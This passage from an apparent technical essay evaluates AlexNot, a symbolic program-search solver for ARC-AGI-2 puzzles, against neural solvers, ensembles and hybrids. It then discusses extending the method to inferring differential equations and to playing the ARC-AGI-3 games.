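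Other solvers have scored higher at much greater cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists total costs for two that use language models to write candidate rules. Eric Pang's solver cost $476, or about $4 per task, and scored 26.0% on the semi-private tasks. Jeremy Berman's cost $3,648, or about $30 per task, and scored 29.4%. Pang's solver thus got about twice AlexNot's score for more than 100,000 times Case and Danger's cost figure, though it may still be better value for someone who needs the answers.

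### Testing the three principles one at a time

A total score doesn't show which parts of a solver produced it. Case and Danger therefore also ran ablations, experiments that remove or change one part of a system and measure the change in score. For example, ranking programs by their errors alone, without regard to length, would test the principle that understanding is compression. Drawing programs at random for the same 30 seconds would test the evolutionary search, and switching off the pattern-matchers would test the hints.

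With only 16 solved tasks, such experiments can detect only large effects. The comparison depends on the tasks that one version solves and the other doesn't. If the missing part made no real difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favour either version, like a coin toss. Five tosses all come up the same way about 6% of the time, and six about 3%. So if a weakened AlexNot gained no tasks, it would have to lose at least six of the 16 for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. The 1,000 training tasks allow a finer comparison, although many of them are easier and the developers can tune their program on them.

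The losses from separate ablations also don't add up to the total. Suppose AlexNot solved four tasks without its matchers and five without evolution. The losses would be 12 and 11, which together exceed the 16 tasks the full system solved. That would mean the parts depend on each other. Good hints help little if the search can't combine them, and a search that rarely starts near a solution is unlikely to find one.

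Ablations of other solvers suggest that guidance may matter most. Hints nearly tripled the number of evaluation tasks that Batorski and colleagues' solver got right, while partial credit increased the number of training tasks FairlySymbolic got right by only a fifth. The solvers and tasks differ, so the comparison is only a rough guide to AlexNot.

The language of primitives isn't one of the three principles, so an ablation of the principles wouldn't measure what it contributes. Yet it may account for much of the gap in score between AlexNot and FairlySymbolic, which also combines evolution with a preference for short programs. Running FairlySymbolic again with AlexNot's primitives could test this. If it then solved 12 tasks instead of three, the language would explain most of the gap.

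### How far symbolic solvers fell

Vahdati and colleagues found that performance drops two- to threefold from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 for every type of solver, and they attribute the drop to longer chains of reasoning. The average task takes 1.3 transformations in ARC-AGI-1 and 2.7 in ARC-AGI-2. A transformation here is a whole step, such as "move the objects down", which may need several primitives.

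The explanation is plausible, but individual results don't support a uniform drop.

| Solver | Type | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Icecuber | Symbolic | 17% | 1.6% | 11-fold |
| FairlySymbolic | Symbolic | 27.5% | 2.5% | 11-fold |
| Berman's solver | Language model writes the rules | 79.6% | 29.4% | 2.7-fold |
| Pang's solver | Language model writes the programs | 77.1% | 26.0% | 3-fold |
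| Wang's hierarchical network | Neural | 40.3% | 5% | 8-fold |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Large language model | 96.0% | 84.6% | 1.1-fold |

The survey's examples of program synthesis are Berman's and Pang's solvers, which both use a language model to generate ideas. The two purely symbolic solvers in the table lost about 90% of their scores. Icecuber's drop was almost inevitable because ARC Prize had removed every task that an entrant from 2020 could solve. FairlySymbolic came years later, but its score fell by a similar proportion.

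Using a neural network to write the programs doesn't guarantee a smaller drop in score from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2 either. SOAR, a solver that trains a language model on its own attempts, had solved 52% of the public ARC-AGI-1 test tasks. In *Solving ARC Prize Tasks by Writing Python Code*, Trelis describes working with Lewis Hemens for three months to extend SOAR to ARC-AGI-2. Their final score was 1.67% on the semi-private tasks, equivalent to two tasks out of 120.

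AlexNot's 13.33% is therefore a good result for a symbolic solver. It is five times FairlySymbolic's score on the second version of ARC-AGI and about half of FairlySymbolic's score on the much easier first version.

### Against the field in December 2026

By the time Case and Danger presented AlexNot, the 2025 scores were no longer a demanding standard. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set entrants a goal of 85% on the private tasks within Kaggle's computing limits, and announced that 2026 would be the last year for this benchmark. The foundation published the results on 4 December. The four teams that passed 85% shared a $150,000 bonus, Faisal reports. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won with 91.25%, and the company Tufa Labs came second.

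Neither Faisal nor EconoTimes describes how Chen's system works, so its win isn't yet evidence for either neural or symbolic methods. All the winning solutions are open source, and anyone can run them offline.

A less prominent result may be more relevant to AlexNot. A neural network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the competition's live leaderboard, which uses the semi-private tasks. That is more than two and a half times AlexNot's public score and above the 31.53% scored by AlexNot's joint entry with NVARC. The network has about one-fiftieth as many weights as NVARC's model. Its score makes it hard to argue, as one still could in 2025, that neural solvers need billions of weights and extensive prior training to do well on ARC-AGI-2. AlexNot probably still costs less to run.

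General-purpose models have scored higher. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so the strongest models now do almost as well on the second version as on the first. Among the listed models from June to November 2026, only NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (1.9%) and Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite (10.3%) scored below AlexNot's 13.33%.

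### How much fluid intelligence is 13%?

Case and Danger write that AlexNot shows how symbolic reasoning alone "can exhibit non-trivial fluid intelligence", which they call "contrary to widespread expectation". At its weakest, the claim means that the score isn't a fluke, which is clearly true. Even a 3×3 output grid has a billion possible colourings, so blind guessing would solve almost nothing. The lower end of the confidence interval, 8%, is also above the 5% that Chollet and colleagues treat as noise.

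A stronger reading is that AlexNot works out rules that were new to both it and its developers, including some that ARC Prize chose for their resistance to brute force. But Chollet's definition weighs skill against experience and built-in knowledge, not running cost. AlexNot's experience is easy to measure, since it gets only a few example pairs per task, but its built-in knowledge is harder to measure because it is spread over the primitives, the priors and the pattern-matchers. Running AlexNot alone on the private tasks would be the best test of how general that knowledge is.

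It would also help to know which 16 tasks AlexNot solved, because the same score could support very different claims about fluid intelligence. If most take a single transformation, AlexNot has mainly shown that it recognises familiar operations. If several take three or more, or involve symbols defined only within the task, it has combined ideas in ways nobody programmed.

For each solved task, a person can read AlexNot's winning program without special tools and judge whether it states the intended rule or got the right grid by coincidence. Nobody can read a rule from the 76 million weights of the network in this way. The person can then draw a few new test grids that follow the same rule and see whether the program still works. Checking all 16 programs would take perhaps an afternoon.

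Icecuber and other symbolic solvers had already shown some ability of this sort. People had reason to doubt that such a solver could get beyond a few percent on ARC-AGI-2. AlexNot did so on the public tasks, although it still failed 104 of the 120.

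## Combining AlexNot with a neural solver

AlexNot needs only a small part of the time allowed for a Kaggle competition run, so Case and Danger used the rest to run NVARC, the neural solver that won the 2025 competition. They submitted a combination of the two programs' answers, which scored 31.53%. They conclude that neural and symbolic methods work better together than either does alone.

### How NVARC solves a puzzle

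Ivan Sorokin and Jean-Francois Puget of NVIDIA built NVARC for a Kaggle competition whose time limit ruled out long reasoning by a large language model. According to NVIDIA, they did the complex reasoning offline, using it to produce practice puzzles. Only smaller, faster models had to run on Kaggle.

ARC Prize publishes about a thousand training tasks, which is very few for a network with billions of weights. The team therefore had language models break puzzles into concepts and build new puzzles in stages. NVARC's code repository lists 103,000 synthetic puzzles and 3.2 million altered ones, about 31 per synthetic puzzle. Developers usually alter a puzzle by rotating or reflecting all of it or by swapping its colours. The hole-counting puzzle still works upside down and with purple in place of blue, but the network can't solve the altered version by repeating a memorised grid.

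Sorokin and Puget then trained Qwen3 4B, an existing language model with four billion weights, on these puzzles. Language models work with text, so a solver of this kind encodes each grid that way, for instance with one digit per cell and one line per row. The model receives the example pairs and the test input and predicts the output cell by cell, without having to output a rule.

On Kaggle, NVARC then applies test-time training to each task. This usually means turning the task's examples into exercises. If a task has three example pairs, the solver hides each pair's output in turn and trains the model to predict it from the other two pairs. Rotations and colour swaps turn these three exercises into hundreds. The model then answers the real test input, and the solver resets the weights for the next task. The name of NVARC's submission notebook refers to LoRA, a technique that saves time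 by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a much smaller set of extra ones.

NVARC took this part from the ARChitects, who won in 2024, and improved it. Their method also helps choose between candidate answers by scoring each one on rotated and mirrored versions of the puzzle. Suppose the model gives a wrong grid a probability of 0.6 when the puzzle is upright, but only 0.1 when it is on its side and 0.1 when it is mirrored. The right grid gets 0.4 each time. Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.006 for the wrong grid and 0.064 for the right one, so the method picks the right grid even though the wrong one scored higher when the puzzle was upright.

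NVARC also includes an improved version of the Tiny Recursive Model, a small network that revises its own answers in up to 16 rounds. NVARC was therefore already an ensemble of two neural solvers before it was combined with AlexNot.

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization in the ARC-AGI Domain* (Ouellette, 2025) compares test-time training with a neural network that writes programs step by step and sees the result of each step before choosing the next. In a controlled experiment on rules that combine familiar steps in new ways, the program-writing network was better at putting together new solutions. The results suggest that test-time training mostly gets a model to use knowledge it already has but would otherwise neglect. If so, NVARC should do best on puzzles that resemble its synthetic ones, and a program search might solve some of the others.

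### What AlexNot added to NVARC's score

Case and Danger report that the ensemble scored 31.53% on "the Kaggle leaderboard", but Kaggle has a live leaderboard for the semi-private tasks and a final one for the private tasks. The score is most likely from the live leaderboard, since entrants see that score during the competition and their private score only after it closes. Kaggle calls the live leaderboard its "public leaderboard", but it doesn't use the public evaluation tasks, on which AlexNot scored 13.33%.

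According to one version of NVIDIA's announcement, NVARC scored 27.64% on the live leaderboard. If the 2026 competition kept the same semi-private tasks, AlexNot added 3.9 percentage points to that score, or between four and five tasks. The usually cited NVARC score of 24.03% is the wrong baseline here because it comes from the private tasks.

| If the 31.53% is from | NVARC alone | Gain | Gain in tasks |
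|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private tasks (more likely) | 27.64% | 3.9 points | 4.7 |
| Private tasks | 24.03% | 7.5 points | 9 |

Even the smaller gain is useful for something that takes less than five minutes to run. But it is small enough that other differences between the entries could matter. Test-time training involves random choices, so NVARC might solve a task or two more or fewer if it ran again, and the 2026 entry may have used different hardware or settings. The best check would be to run NVARC several times each with and without AlexNot, under the same conditions.

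### The arithmetic of overlap

The most that a second solver can add is the share of tasks that it solves and the first one doesn't. For two solvers with perfectly combined answers,

combined score = score of A + score of B − share of tasks that both solve

With round figures of 24% for NVARC and 13% for AlexNot, the result can be anywhere from 24% to 37%.

| Overlap | Calculation | Combined score |
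|---|---|---|
| NVARC solves everything AlexNot solves | 24 + 13 − 13 | 24% |
| Successes are independent | 24 + 13 − (0.24 × 13) | 34% |
| No task in common | 24 + 13 − 0 | 37% |

On the live leaderboard, NVARC alone scored 27.64%. Assuming that AlexNot would also score 13.33% there, the same calculation gives a combined score of about 37% if their successes were independent and 41% if they didn't overlap. The combined solver actually scored 31.53%, much closer to 27.64% than to 41%. If the answers were combined perfectly, this implies that NVARC could already solve about 11 of AlexNot's 16 tasks, compared with the four or five expected if their successes were independent.

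This doesn't mean that the two programs work in similar ways, because some puzzles are easier than others for almost any solver. Suppose half the tasks are easy and half are too hard for both programs, and that NVARC solves 48% of the easy ones and AlexNot solves 26%. Their overall scores are then 24% and 13%. Even if their successes on the easy tasks are independent, both solve 12.5% of the easy tasks, or about 6% of all tasks. Together they then solve 31% of all tasks instead of 34%.

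### Sharing two attempts

A perfect combination would submit the right answer whenever either solver had found it. But ARC-AGI-2 allows only two attempts per test input, and each solver can use both by itself.

The simplest compromise is to give each solver one attempt. Suppose 21 of NVARC's 24 percentage points come from its first answer and the other three from its second, and AlexNot's first answer is right on 12% of tasks. If the two solvers' successes are independent, the ensemble scores 21 + (0.79 × 12), or about 30.5%. If AlexNot solves only tasks that NVARC's first answer also solves, the ensemble scores 21%, three points below NVARC alone.

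A more careful ensemble divides the attempts differently for each puzzle. If NVARC gives its two best grids probabilities of 50% and 5%, and AlexNot gives its best grid 30%, the ensemble should submit the 50% grid and the 30% grid. If AlexNot has found no program that fits the examples, NVARC should get both attempts. When both solvers predict the same grid, it uses only one attempt, and the other can go to the next-best grid. The shared grid is also more likely to be correct, because two such different programs will seldom produce the same wrong grid by chance, although a misleading pattern could still lead both solvers to the same wrong answer.

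This requires probabilities that mean the same thing for both solvers. AlexNot's approximate distribution of answers is useful here only if it is well calibrated. An overconfident wrong answer from AlexNot could displace a correct second answer from NVARC.

*Compositional Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Das, Ghugarkar and colleagues, 2026) combines two solvers and uses a separate program, a "meta-classifier", to choose between their answers. The paper's own solver and Berman's, which evolves rules written in English, each supply two candidate grids. The meta-classifier picks the most promising of the four, then the most promising of the remaining three. On the public ARC-AGI-2 tasks, the paper's solver scored 24.4% alone, Berman's scored 26.6%, and the ensemble scored 30.8%. The gain over the better solver was 4.2 points, or five tasks, similar to AlexNot's contribution to NVARC. If the two solvers'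 successes had been independent and the meta-classifier had always chosen correctly, the ensemble would have scored 44.5%. The shortfall may come partly from the solvers succeeding on the same tasks more often than chance would predict, and partly from the meta-classifier passing over correct grids. Counting the tasks with a correct grid among the four candidates would separate the two causes.

### Combining the methods inside one solver

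An ensemble combines two finished programs that work independently during the search. Das and colleagues' own solver is more closely integrated, with ordinary code and a language model working on the same answer.

The solver begins with code that treats the most common colour as background, groups the remaining cells into objects, and records each object's size, position, colours and enclosed holes. In the hole-counting puzzle, this would supply the numbers the rule depends on. The solver then looks for 22 basic patterns that could explain the change from input to output. Code tests for some of the patterns and a language model tests for others, but the model's suggestions must refer to objects, colours and positions that the first stage has found. Patterns that recur across the examples go into a short hint. Finally, the Grok-4 language model receives the puzzle and the hint and predicts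 the output several times, and the solver takes a majority vote for each cell.

Das and colleagues tested the hint and the vote separately.

| Version | Public ARC-AGI-2 tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Grok-4, one answer, no hint | 15.0% |
| Grok-4, vote, no hint | 17.5% |
| Grok-4, one answer, with hint | 20.5% |
| Grok-4, vote, with hint | 24.4% |

Das and colleagues report an improvement from 16.0%, the score they list for Grok-4, to 24.4%. In their table, voting alone raises the score to 17.5%, which is a fairer baseline, and the hint accounts for the remaining 6.9 points. Preparing the hint takes extra computing, some of it by a language model, and they acknowledge that their test doesn't fully separate the effect of symbolic structure from the effect of more work per puzzle.

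*Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis for the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* (Joffe and Eliasmith, 2026) mixes the two methods at a lower level. Its solver uses a vector symbolic algebra, which represents each symbol, such as "colour", "red", "shape" or "square", as a long list of numbers. To represent a red square, the solver binds "colour" to "red" and "shape" to "square", then adds the results into a single list. To find the object's colour, it reverses the binding with "colour" and gets a list that closely resembles the one for "red". The solver can thus handle structured descriptions in a form that also suits neural networks and allows approximate matches.

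The solver represents the objects in a puzzle this way and searches for programs about them. It solved 13.5% of the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks and 3.5% of the evaluation tasks, well below the 32.1% and 15.1% solved by the purely symbolic MADIL. Joffe and Eliasmith also aimed for efficiency and a plausible model of human thought, so the score isn't the only measure of their work. But it shows that a hybrid can be weaker than a good symbolic solver.

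The clearest evidence that the two approaches are complementary is a 2024 paper by Wen-Ding Li, Kevin Ellis and colleagues, which won first prize in the ARC Prize paper awards. They compared induction, in which a model writes a program for the rule and the computer runs it, with transduction, in which a model predicts the output grid directly. According to ARC Prize, they concluded that the two are highly complementary. The models solved different tasks even though they had the same neural architecture and were trained on the same puzzles. The program-writing model was better at exact calculation and at combining several concepts, while direct prediction was better at rules that are easy to see but hard to define.

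Both of Li and colleagues' models were neural, but only one produced its answers through a program that a computer could run and check. Their result therefore supports adding programs to a neural solver, but it doesn't show that the programs have to come from a symbolic search such as AlexNot's.

Developers have also put great effort into program-writing with little success. G. Barbadillo, known online as ironbar, came fifth in 2025 after spending most of the competition on a network that guided a program search and learned from its own failed programs. The guided search did better than search alone with the same number of attempts, but solved none of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. Barbadillo's best entry was a slightly adapted version of the previous year's method, direct prediction with test-time training. Trelis also reported a low score for models that write Python.

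### Is neural plus symbolic better than either alone?

Case and Danger's ensemble scored higher than either of its parts. But nearly any two solvers that make different mistakes, even two neural ones, will do better together, so the result doesn't show that AlexNot helped because it is symbolic. A useful control would pair NVARC with MindsAI, the neural entry that came third in 2025 with 12.64%, about the same as AlexNot's score. If AlexNot added more tasks than MindsAI did, the difference in method would be the likely reason. Either way, AlexNot would have a practical advantage, because it takes hardly any time away from NVARC, while MindsAI needs the graphics cards that NVARC uses.

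The claim also doesn't apply to every neural solver, since the 76-million-weight network from the 2026 competition outscored the ensemble. Faisal attributes the year's progress on interactive games to "symbolic reasoning and test-time adaptation", so the 2026 results can be read as supporting both neural and symbolic approaches.

For the strongest models, the question is now whether adding symbolic tools helps. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had language models write the rules of each interactive game as a program, test it against everything observed so far, and use it to plan. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public games by itself and 95.35% with this system, which left its weights unchanged. The match with AlexNot's score is a coincidence, since the puzzles and scoring rules differ. Some of the gain may come from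 retries, because the system replays a game at a higher reasoning setting if the score is below 80 and keeps the better result.

Adding tools to a solver can also make it perform worse. ARC Prize describes a prize-winning entry from the first round of its 2026 games competition that scored best with all its additional tools switched off. A model may work better with its own methods than with those a developer chose for it.

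OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra seems to have developed such methods. ARC Prize reports that while playing the games, the model wrote down how they worked as logical rules and invented a shorthand for keeping track of them. In one game, it recorded the level, the direction a central hub was pointing and the lengths of several moving parts, and matched each operation to its exact controls.

Marcus found these notes vindicating. They support one of his long-standing claims, that reasoning well about an unfamiliar world takes something like symbols and rules. He also called his reaction very tentative and regretted that so little is known about how the system works.

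Proponents of neural methods can reply that a neural network learned to write those notes, just as it learned to write English, and that the same network interpreted them, without anyone building in a symbolic component. On this view, Astra is evidence that developers can leave symbols out and let training produce them when they are useful. Astra also did far better when the testing software preserved its internal reasoning between moves than when it preserved only the notes, so the written symbols did not hold everything the model needed.

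The two sides partly disagree about what "symbolic" means. Astra's notes qualify if it means that a system uses explicit rules, but not if the rules must run as code with the same result every time, because the network may misread or ignore its own shorthand. AlexNot's programs and those in Zeng and colleagues' system meet the stricter definition. There is no sharp boundary, since a developer could train a network on programs and their results until it could predict the results without running anything. The evidence favours explicit rules under both definitions, but it gives much less support to having people write them.

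### Language models that write their own symbolic parts

Case and Danger also sketch ways to "make LLMs convert themselves to Neuro-Symbolic hybrids" by combining ideas from DreamCoder and AlexNot with coding agents, which are large language models (LLMs) that can write, run and correct programs. The proposal is a design and not yet a working system.

The language model could write new primitives and pattern-matchers, and DreamCoder's method could collect recurring pieces of code in a library. An AlexNot-style search would then combine the library's pieces, score the results and call the language model only if it found nothing good enough.

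Suppose a company's model has to convert thousands of untidy dates to one format. It converts the first few hundred itself, then writes a short program and tests it on those dates. After that, the program converts the dates it can, and the model converts those the program can't parse. If the model costs one cent per date and the program, which costs almost nothing to run, handles 80% of the dates, the average cost falls to 0.2 cents per date.

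Case and Danger probably mean savings of this kind when they call their approach "business-incentive-gradient-compatible", a phrase that alludes to gradient descent and its many small improvements. A company could replace neural work with code one piece at a time and profit from each replacement, so it wouldn't need to believe in symbolic AI or pay for a complete redesign first.

Other developers have already built parts of this. Eric Pang (ctpang) describes his ARC solver, which has a growing library of programs, as inspired by DreamCoder. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, an agent writes a Python model of the game it is playing, checks it against past observations, and rewrites it in a simpler form. This rewriting is a practical substitute for minimising description length, so it follows much the same principle as AlexNot's score. Both systems still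 depend on a language model for every new idea.

The main risk is the same one AlexNot faces with short rules. A program that has correctly converted several hundred American dates will read 03/04 as March 4, even in a British document where it means 3 April. The program's past results would not reveal the mistake. The system would have to detect that the new dates come from a different source and return them to the model.

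The method also needs a way to measure errors. A date or a grid is easy to check, but no comparable test exists for whether a letter of condolence is tactful, so the search would have no reliable score to improve. Code would probably take over routine work with checkable answers first and leave the rest to the network. How far a language model could convert itself into code depends on how much of its work is routine and checkable.

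## Using the method on differential equations and interactive games

Case and Danger adapted AlexNot to scientific data to show that their method isn't limited to coloured grids. The new program, AlexNot-ODE, searches for ordinary differential equations (ODEs) that fit measurements made over time. They report that it rediscovers real-world equations from physics, the life sciences and business, even when the measurements are few and noisy. They also sketch how AlexNot might learn to play unfamiliar games and, eventually, to invent things.

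### From measurements to an equation

A differential equation gives the speed at which something changes, depending on its current state. One example is logistic growth, a standard model of a population with limited food or space:

dP/dt = rP(1 − P/K)

Here dP/dt is the speed at which the population P grows, r is its growth rate when there is plenty of room, and K is the ceiling. If r is 0.5 and K is 100, a population of 20 grows by 0.5 × 20 × 0.8 = 8 per unit of time. At 50 it grows by 12.5, at 90 by 4.5, and at 100 it stops growing. A population that starts at 20 reaches 29 after one unit of time, 65 after four and 97 after ten, tracing an S-shaped curve.

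AlexNot-ODE must infer the equation from points near such a curve. This resembles an ARC puzzle in which the input is the current state and the output is the change. Short equations are common in all three fields. Under Newton's law of cooling, for example, an object loses heat in proportion to how much warmer it is than its surroundings. Frank Bass's 1969 marketing model predicts sales of a new product from two groups of buyers, those who decide for themselves and those who copy earlier buyers.

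Unlike "mirror", the logistic equation contains constants, and each could be any number. If r is set to 0.4 instead of 0.5, the right formula gives 55 after four units of time instead of 65. A search would probably discard the formula because of that error, so it has to tune each formula's constants before scoring it.

The constants also add to the description length, AlexNot's combined measure of length and error. By a standard approximation, each constant should get about half of log₂ n bits for n readings, which is 2 bits for 16 readings and 5 bits for 1,000. Further digits would only describe the noise. An exact fit is a good sign on a grid puzzle but a bad one here, because a polynomial with as many constants as readings can pass through every point, noise included.

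### How noise swamps the growth rate

The obvious approach, finding a formula that predicts growth rates calculated from pairs of readings, is unreliable when the readings are close together. If each reading has a typical error of 1, the difference between two readings has a typical error of √2, or about 1.4, because the two errors sometimes add up and sometimes cancel. Dividing by the time between the readings gives the error of the growth rate. This is 1.4 for readings one unit apart, but 14 for readings 0.1 apart, which is larger than the true rate of 8.

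Readings further apart reduce the noise but blur the curve, because they average the growth rate over a period in which it changes.

| Time between readings | Error from noise | True average growth rate | Difference from the starting rate of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 14.1 | 8.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 9.2 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 10.2 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.35 | 11.2 | 3.2 |

One remedy is smoothing, which estimates each rate from many readings. Eleven readings at intervals of 0.1 cover one unit of time, and the slope of the best straight line through them has an error of about 0.95. But smoothing needs closely spaced readings. If the eleven readings are one unit apart, they cover the whole S-shaped curve, and a straight line through them is almost useless for estimating the growth rate at the start.

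Simulation works better with sparse data. The solver takes a candidate equation, starts it at the first reading, calculates the population in small time steps, and compares the resulting curve with the other readings. It does not estimate a growth rate, so the errors stay at 1. The first reading is noisy too, so the solver usually treats the starting value as one more constant to tune.

The drawback of simulation is the extra computing. If a simulation takes 1,000 steps and the solver tries 100 settings of the constants, each formula requires 100,000 calculations. The solver can also reject the right equation when the system is chaotic, as the weather is, because a tiny error in the starting value soon produces a very different curve. The usual solution is to simulate many short stretches instead of one long one.

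### Different equations, nearly the same curve

Even a careful search can find the wrong equation if the readings cover too little of the system's behaviour. Exponential growth at a rate of 0.38 and the logistic equation both take a population from 20 to 29 in one unit of time. After two units, exponential growth predicts just under 43 and the logistic equation just over 40, which are hard to tell apart when each reading has an error of 1. After ten units, exponential growth predicts nearly 900 and the logistic equation predicts 97.

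Even a longer series may not be enough to identify the right equation. The Gompertz equation, dP/dt = aP ln(K/P), which biologists use to model tumour growth, also produces an S-shaped curve. With a = 0.33 and the same start and ceiling, it stays within about 4 of the logistic curve. If each reading has an error of 5, six readings are not enough to tell the two apart reliably.

A second series from a different starting point can distinguish the logistic equation from the Gompertz equation. At a population of 150, above the ceiling, the logistic equation predicts a fall of 37.5 per unit of time and the Gompertz equation a fall of 20. *Predicting symbolic ODEs from multiple trajectories* (2025) is about inferring one equation from several series.

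Some systems also have a variable that nobody measured. A pendulum passes its lowest point both moving left and moving right, so no formula can predict the change in position from the position alone. The solver has to introduce a second variable, velocity, and work out its values from the position readings.

### SINDy, PySR and ODEFormer

Researchers had good tools for this problem long before AlexNot-ODE. In 2009, Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson used evolutionary search to recover laws of motion from recordings of swinging pendulums. Because symbolic search was already known to find equations, AlexNot-ODE is more useful as evidence that one design can handle very different problems.

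SINDy, which Steven Brunton, Joshua Proctor and Nathan Kutz introduced in 2016, starts from a list of possible terms instead of searching through formulas. The user supplies the list, such as P, P² and P³, and SINDy estimates each term's coefficient in the equation for the growth rate. It drops the terms with small coefficients, estimates the rest again, and repeats this until the list stops changing. The growth rate in the logistic equation above can be written as 0.5P − 0.005P², so SINDy should keep only P and P².

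With a cutoff of 0.1, however, SINDy would drop the second term and produce an equation for exponential growth. Measuring the population in hundreds turns the equation into 0.5p − 0.5p², and both terms survive. SINDy is very fast, but its results depend on choices such as the unit of measurement, on good estimates of the growth rate, and on the user listing the right terms. A later variant, weak SINDy, handles noise better because it compares totals over stretches of time instead of rates at single moments.

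PySR, by Miles Cranmer, is the most similar of these tools to AlexNot. It evolves several populations of formulas, tunes their constants and keeps the most accurate formula at each level of complexity, so the user can see how much each additional term improves accuracy. PySR looks for a formula linking one set of numbers to another, so the user normally has to estimate the growth rates before it can find a differential equation.

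ODEFormer is a neural network trained on artificial equations and the curves they produce. It takes a series of measurements and outputs an equation directly, without estimating growth rates. Its developers tested it on readings with 5% noise and with half the time points missing at random. Like NVARC on grid puzzles, it does most of its learning in advance. *LLM-ODE* (2026) applies large language models to the same problem.

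All of these methods produce formulas that people can read. Readable rules set AlexNot apart from most of its competitors on grid puzzles, but they give it no advantage here. To improve on these methods, AlexNot-ODE would have to be more accurate, work with worse data or need less adjustment by the user.

### What a fair comparison would need

Several collections of test equations exist. The older AI Feynman collection consists of physics formulas, few of which describe change over time. ODEBench contains only differential equations, and *MDBench* (2025) adds systematic tests with noisy data. According to the review *Data-driven discovery of governing differential equations across physical systems* (2026), research is moving from textbook equations towards real systems that scientists can measure only partly and with noise.

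*SysBio-SR* (2026) covers models from systems biology and distinguishes whether an equation reproduces the curve from whether it contains the right mechanism, such as which substances react and how their rates depend on each other. A Gompertz equation that fitted logistic data would reproduce the curve but have the wrong mechanism. Each model comes with a description of its reactions, so researchers can check both.

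| Collection | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| AI Feynman | 100 formulas | Mostly physics |
| ODEBench | 63 systems, 117 equations | Various sciences, up to four variables |
| *MDBench* | 77 systems, 141 equations | Various sciences, up to six variables |
| *SysBio-SR* | 198 systems | Biology, with known mechanisms |

In a fair comparison, AlexNot-ODE, SINDy, PySR and ODEFormer would all get the same noisy readings and the same computing time. SINDy's list of terms should cover the same functions the other programs can use. The researchers would repeat each test with fresh noise, since a method may find the equation in one draw and miss it in the next. They would also have to simplify the answers before marking them, because 0.5P(1 − P/100) and 0.5P − 0.005P² are equivalent, but a text comparison would count one of them as wrong.

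A further problem with testing a solver on famous equations is that its developer knows them and may unintentionally choose building blocks that suit them. A language model may have memorised them, and could recognise logistic growth from the word "population" alone. Testing on equations invented after the program is finished would avoid both problems, as hidden tasks do for ARC-AGI.

How to test a solver also depends on where the data comes from. If a computer generates the readings from an equation and adds random noise, that equation is exactly right, and a solver can find it. Real animals migrate and fall ill, so the logistic equation is at best approximately true of them. For real populations, checking whether the solver's equation predicts later readings, or a population with a different starting size, is a better test than checking whether it matches the textbook equation.

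### Games without instructions

A game also has rules for how one state leads to the next, but the change depends on the player's actions. ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of such games. The solver receives a 64×64 grid in up to 16 colours and a list of permitted actions, but no explanation of what the actions do, which shapes are objects, or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels combine the same rules in harder ways. *Schema* (2026) counts 25 public games with 183 levels, 55 semi-private games and 55 private ones for the competition.

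The score compares the number of actions a solver takes with the number a typical first-time human player needs. For a completed level it is

level score = (human actions / solver's actions)², with a maximum of 1

*Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that if people need 40 actions and the solver takes 80, it gets 25%. With 400 actions it gets 1%. Later levels count for more. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) explains that a restart counts as an action and the earlier moves stay on the record.

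Trial and error in the game therefore lowers the score, but a solver can test a million programs between two moves without losing a point. In principle, this suits a program search that needs little compute, like AlexNot's.

### What AlexNot would have to add

ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), lists four abilities that the games require: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Modelling means working out rules that predict what will happen, which AlexNot already does for static grids. Case and Danger sketch a design for extending it to games as future work, but report no score. The extension would need some version of the other three abilities.

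AlexNot keeps several programs, which could help it explore. Suppose four programs explain everything so far and are equally probable. If all four predict that pressing "up" moves a blue square up by one cell, pressing it would give no information about which is correct. If two predict that "right" moves the square one cell and two predict that it slides to the wall, pressing "right" rules out half of them and yields one bit of information. An action for which all four make different predictions yields two bits. If the result matches none of them, the solver has to search again.

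At the start there are no programs to compare, so the solver needs guesses about what to try. ARC Prize describes Reki, a June 2026 competition entry that gets some of its guesses from hand-written rules, much like AlexNot's pattern-matchers. For fallback or exploratory clicks, it favours small, rare-coloured shapes that look like buttons. If clicking one kind of object never changes anything, it stops clicking that kind for the rest of the level. However, Reki leaves the main decisions to a neural network.

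A game's goal is harder for a program inductor to learn than its rules. Every move provides a before-and-after pair for learning the rules, but the inductor has no example of winning until it wins. If it wins the first level in 40 moves, it has one winning grid and 40 non-winning ones, and can search for a test that is true only of the winning grid. "The blue square is on the green cell" and "no keys are left" may both qualify, and the second level may show which is right. To win the first level, it has to guess a goal from what usually matters in games, such as reaching an unusual object.

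Planning is the part closest to standard computer search. With four possible moves, there are about a trillion sequences of 20 moves. But if only the player's position matters, a 64×64 grid has just 4,096 positions, and a search that records visited positions needs to examine each one only once. A door that can be open or closed doubles the number of states to 8,192. Twenty independent on-off switches would raise it to more than four billion, and the solver would need shortcuts.

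Small errors in the rules add up over a long plan. If a program predicts each move correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, a 40-move plan succeeds only 67% of the time. The solver should therefore compare every new grid with its prediction and make a new plan as soon as they differ. Hidden quantities, such as remaining fuel, cause the same problem as a pendulum's velocity. Two identical grids can lead to different results, so the program has to keep track of the hidden quantity as well as the grid.

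### Language models already play this way

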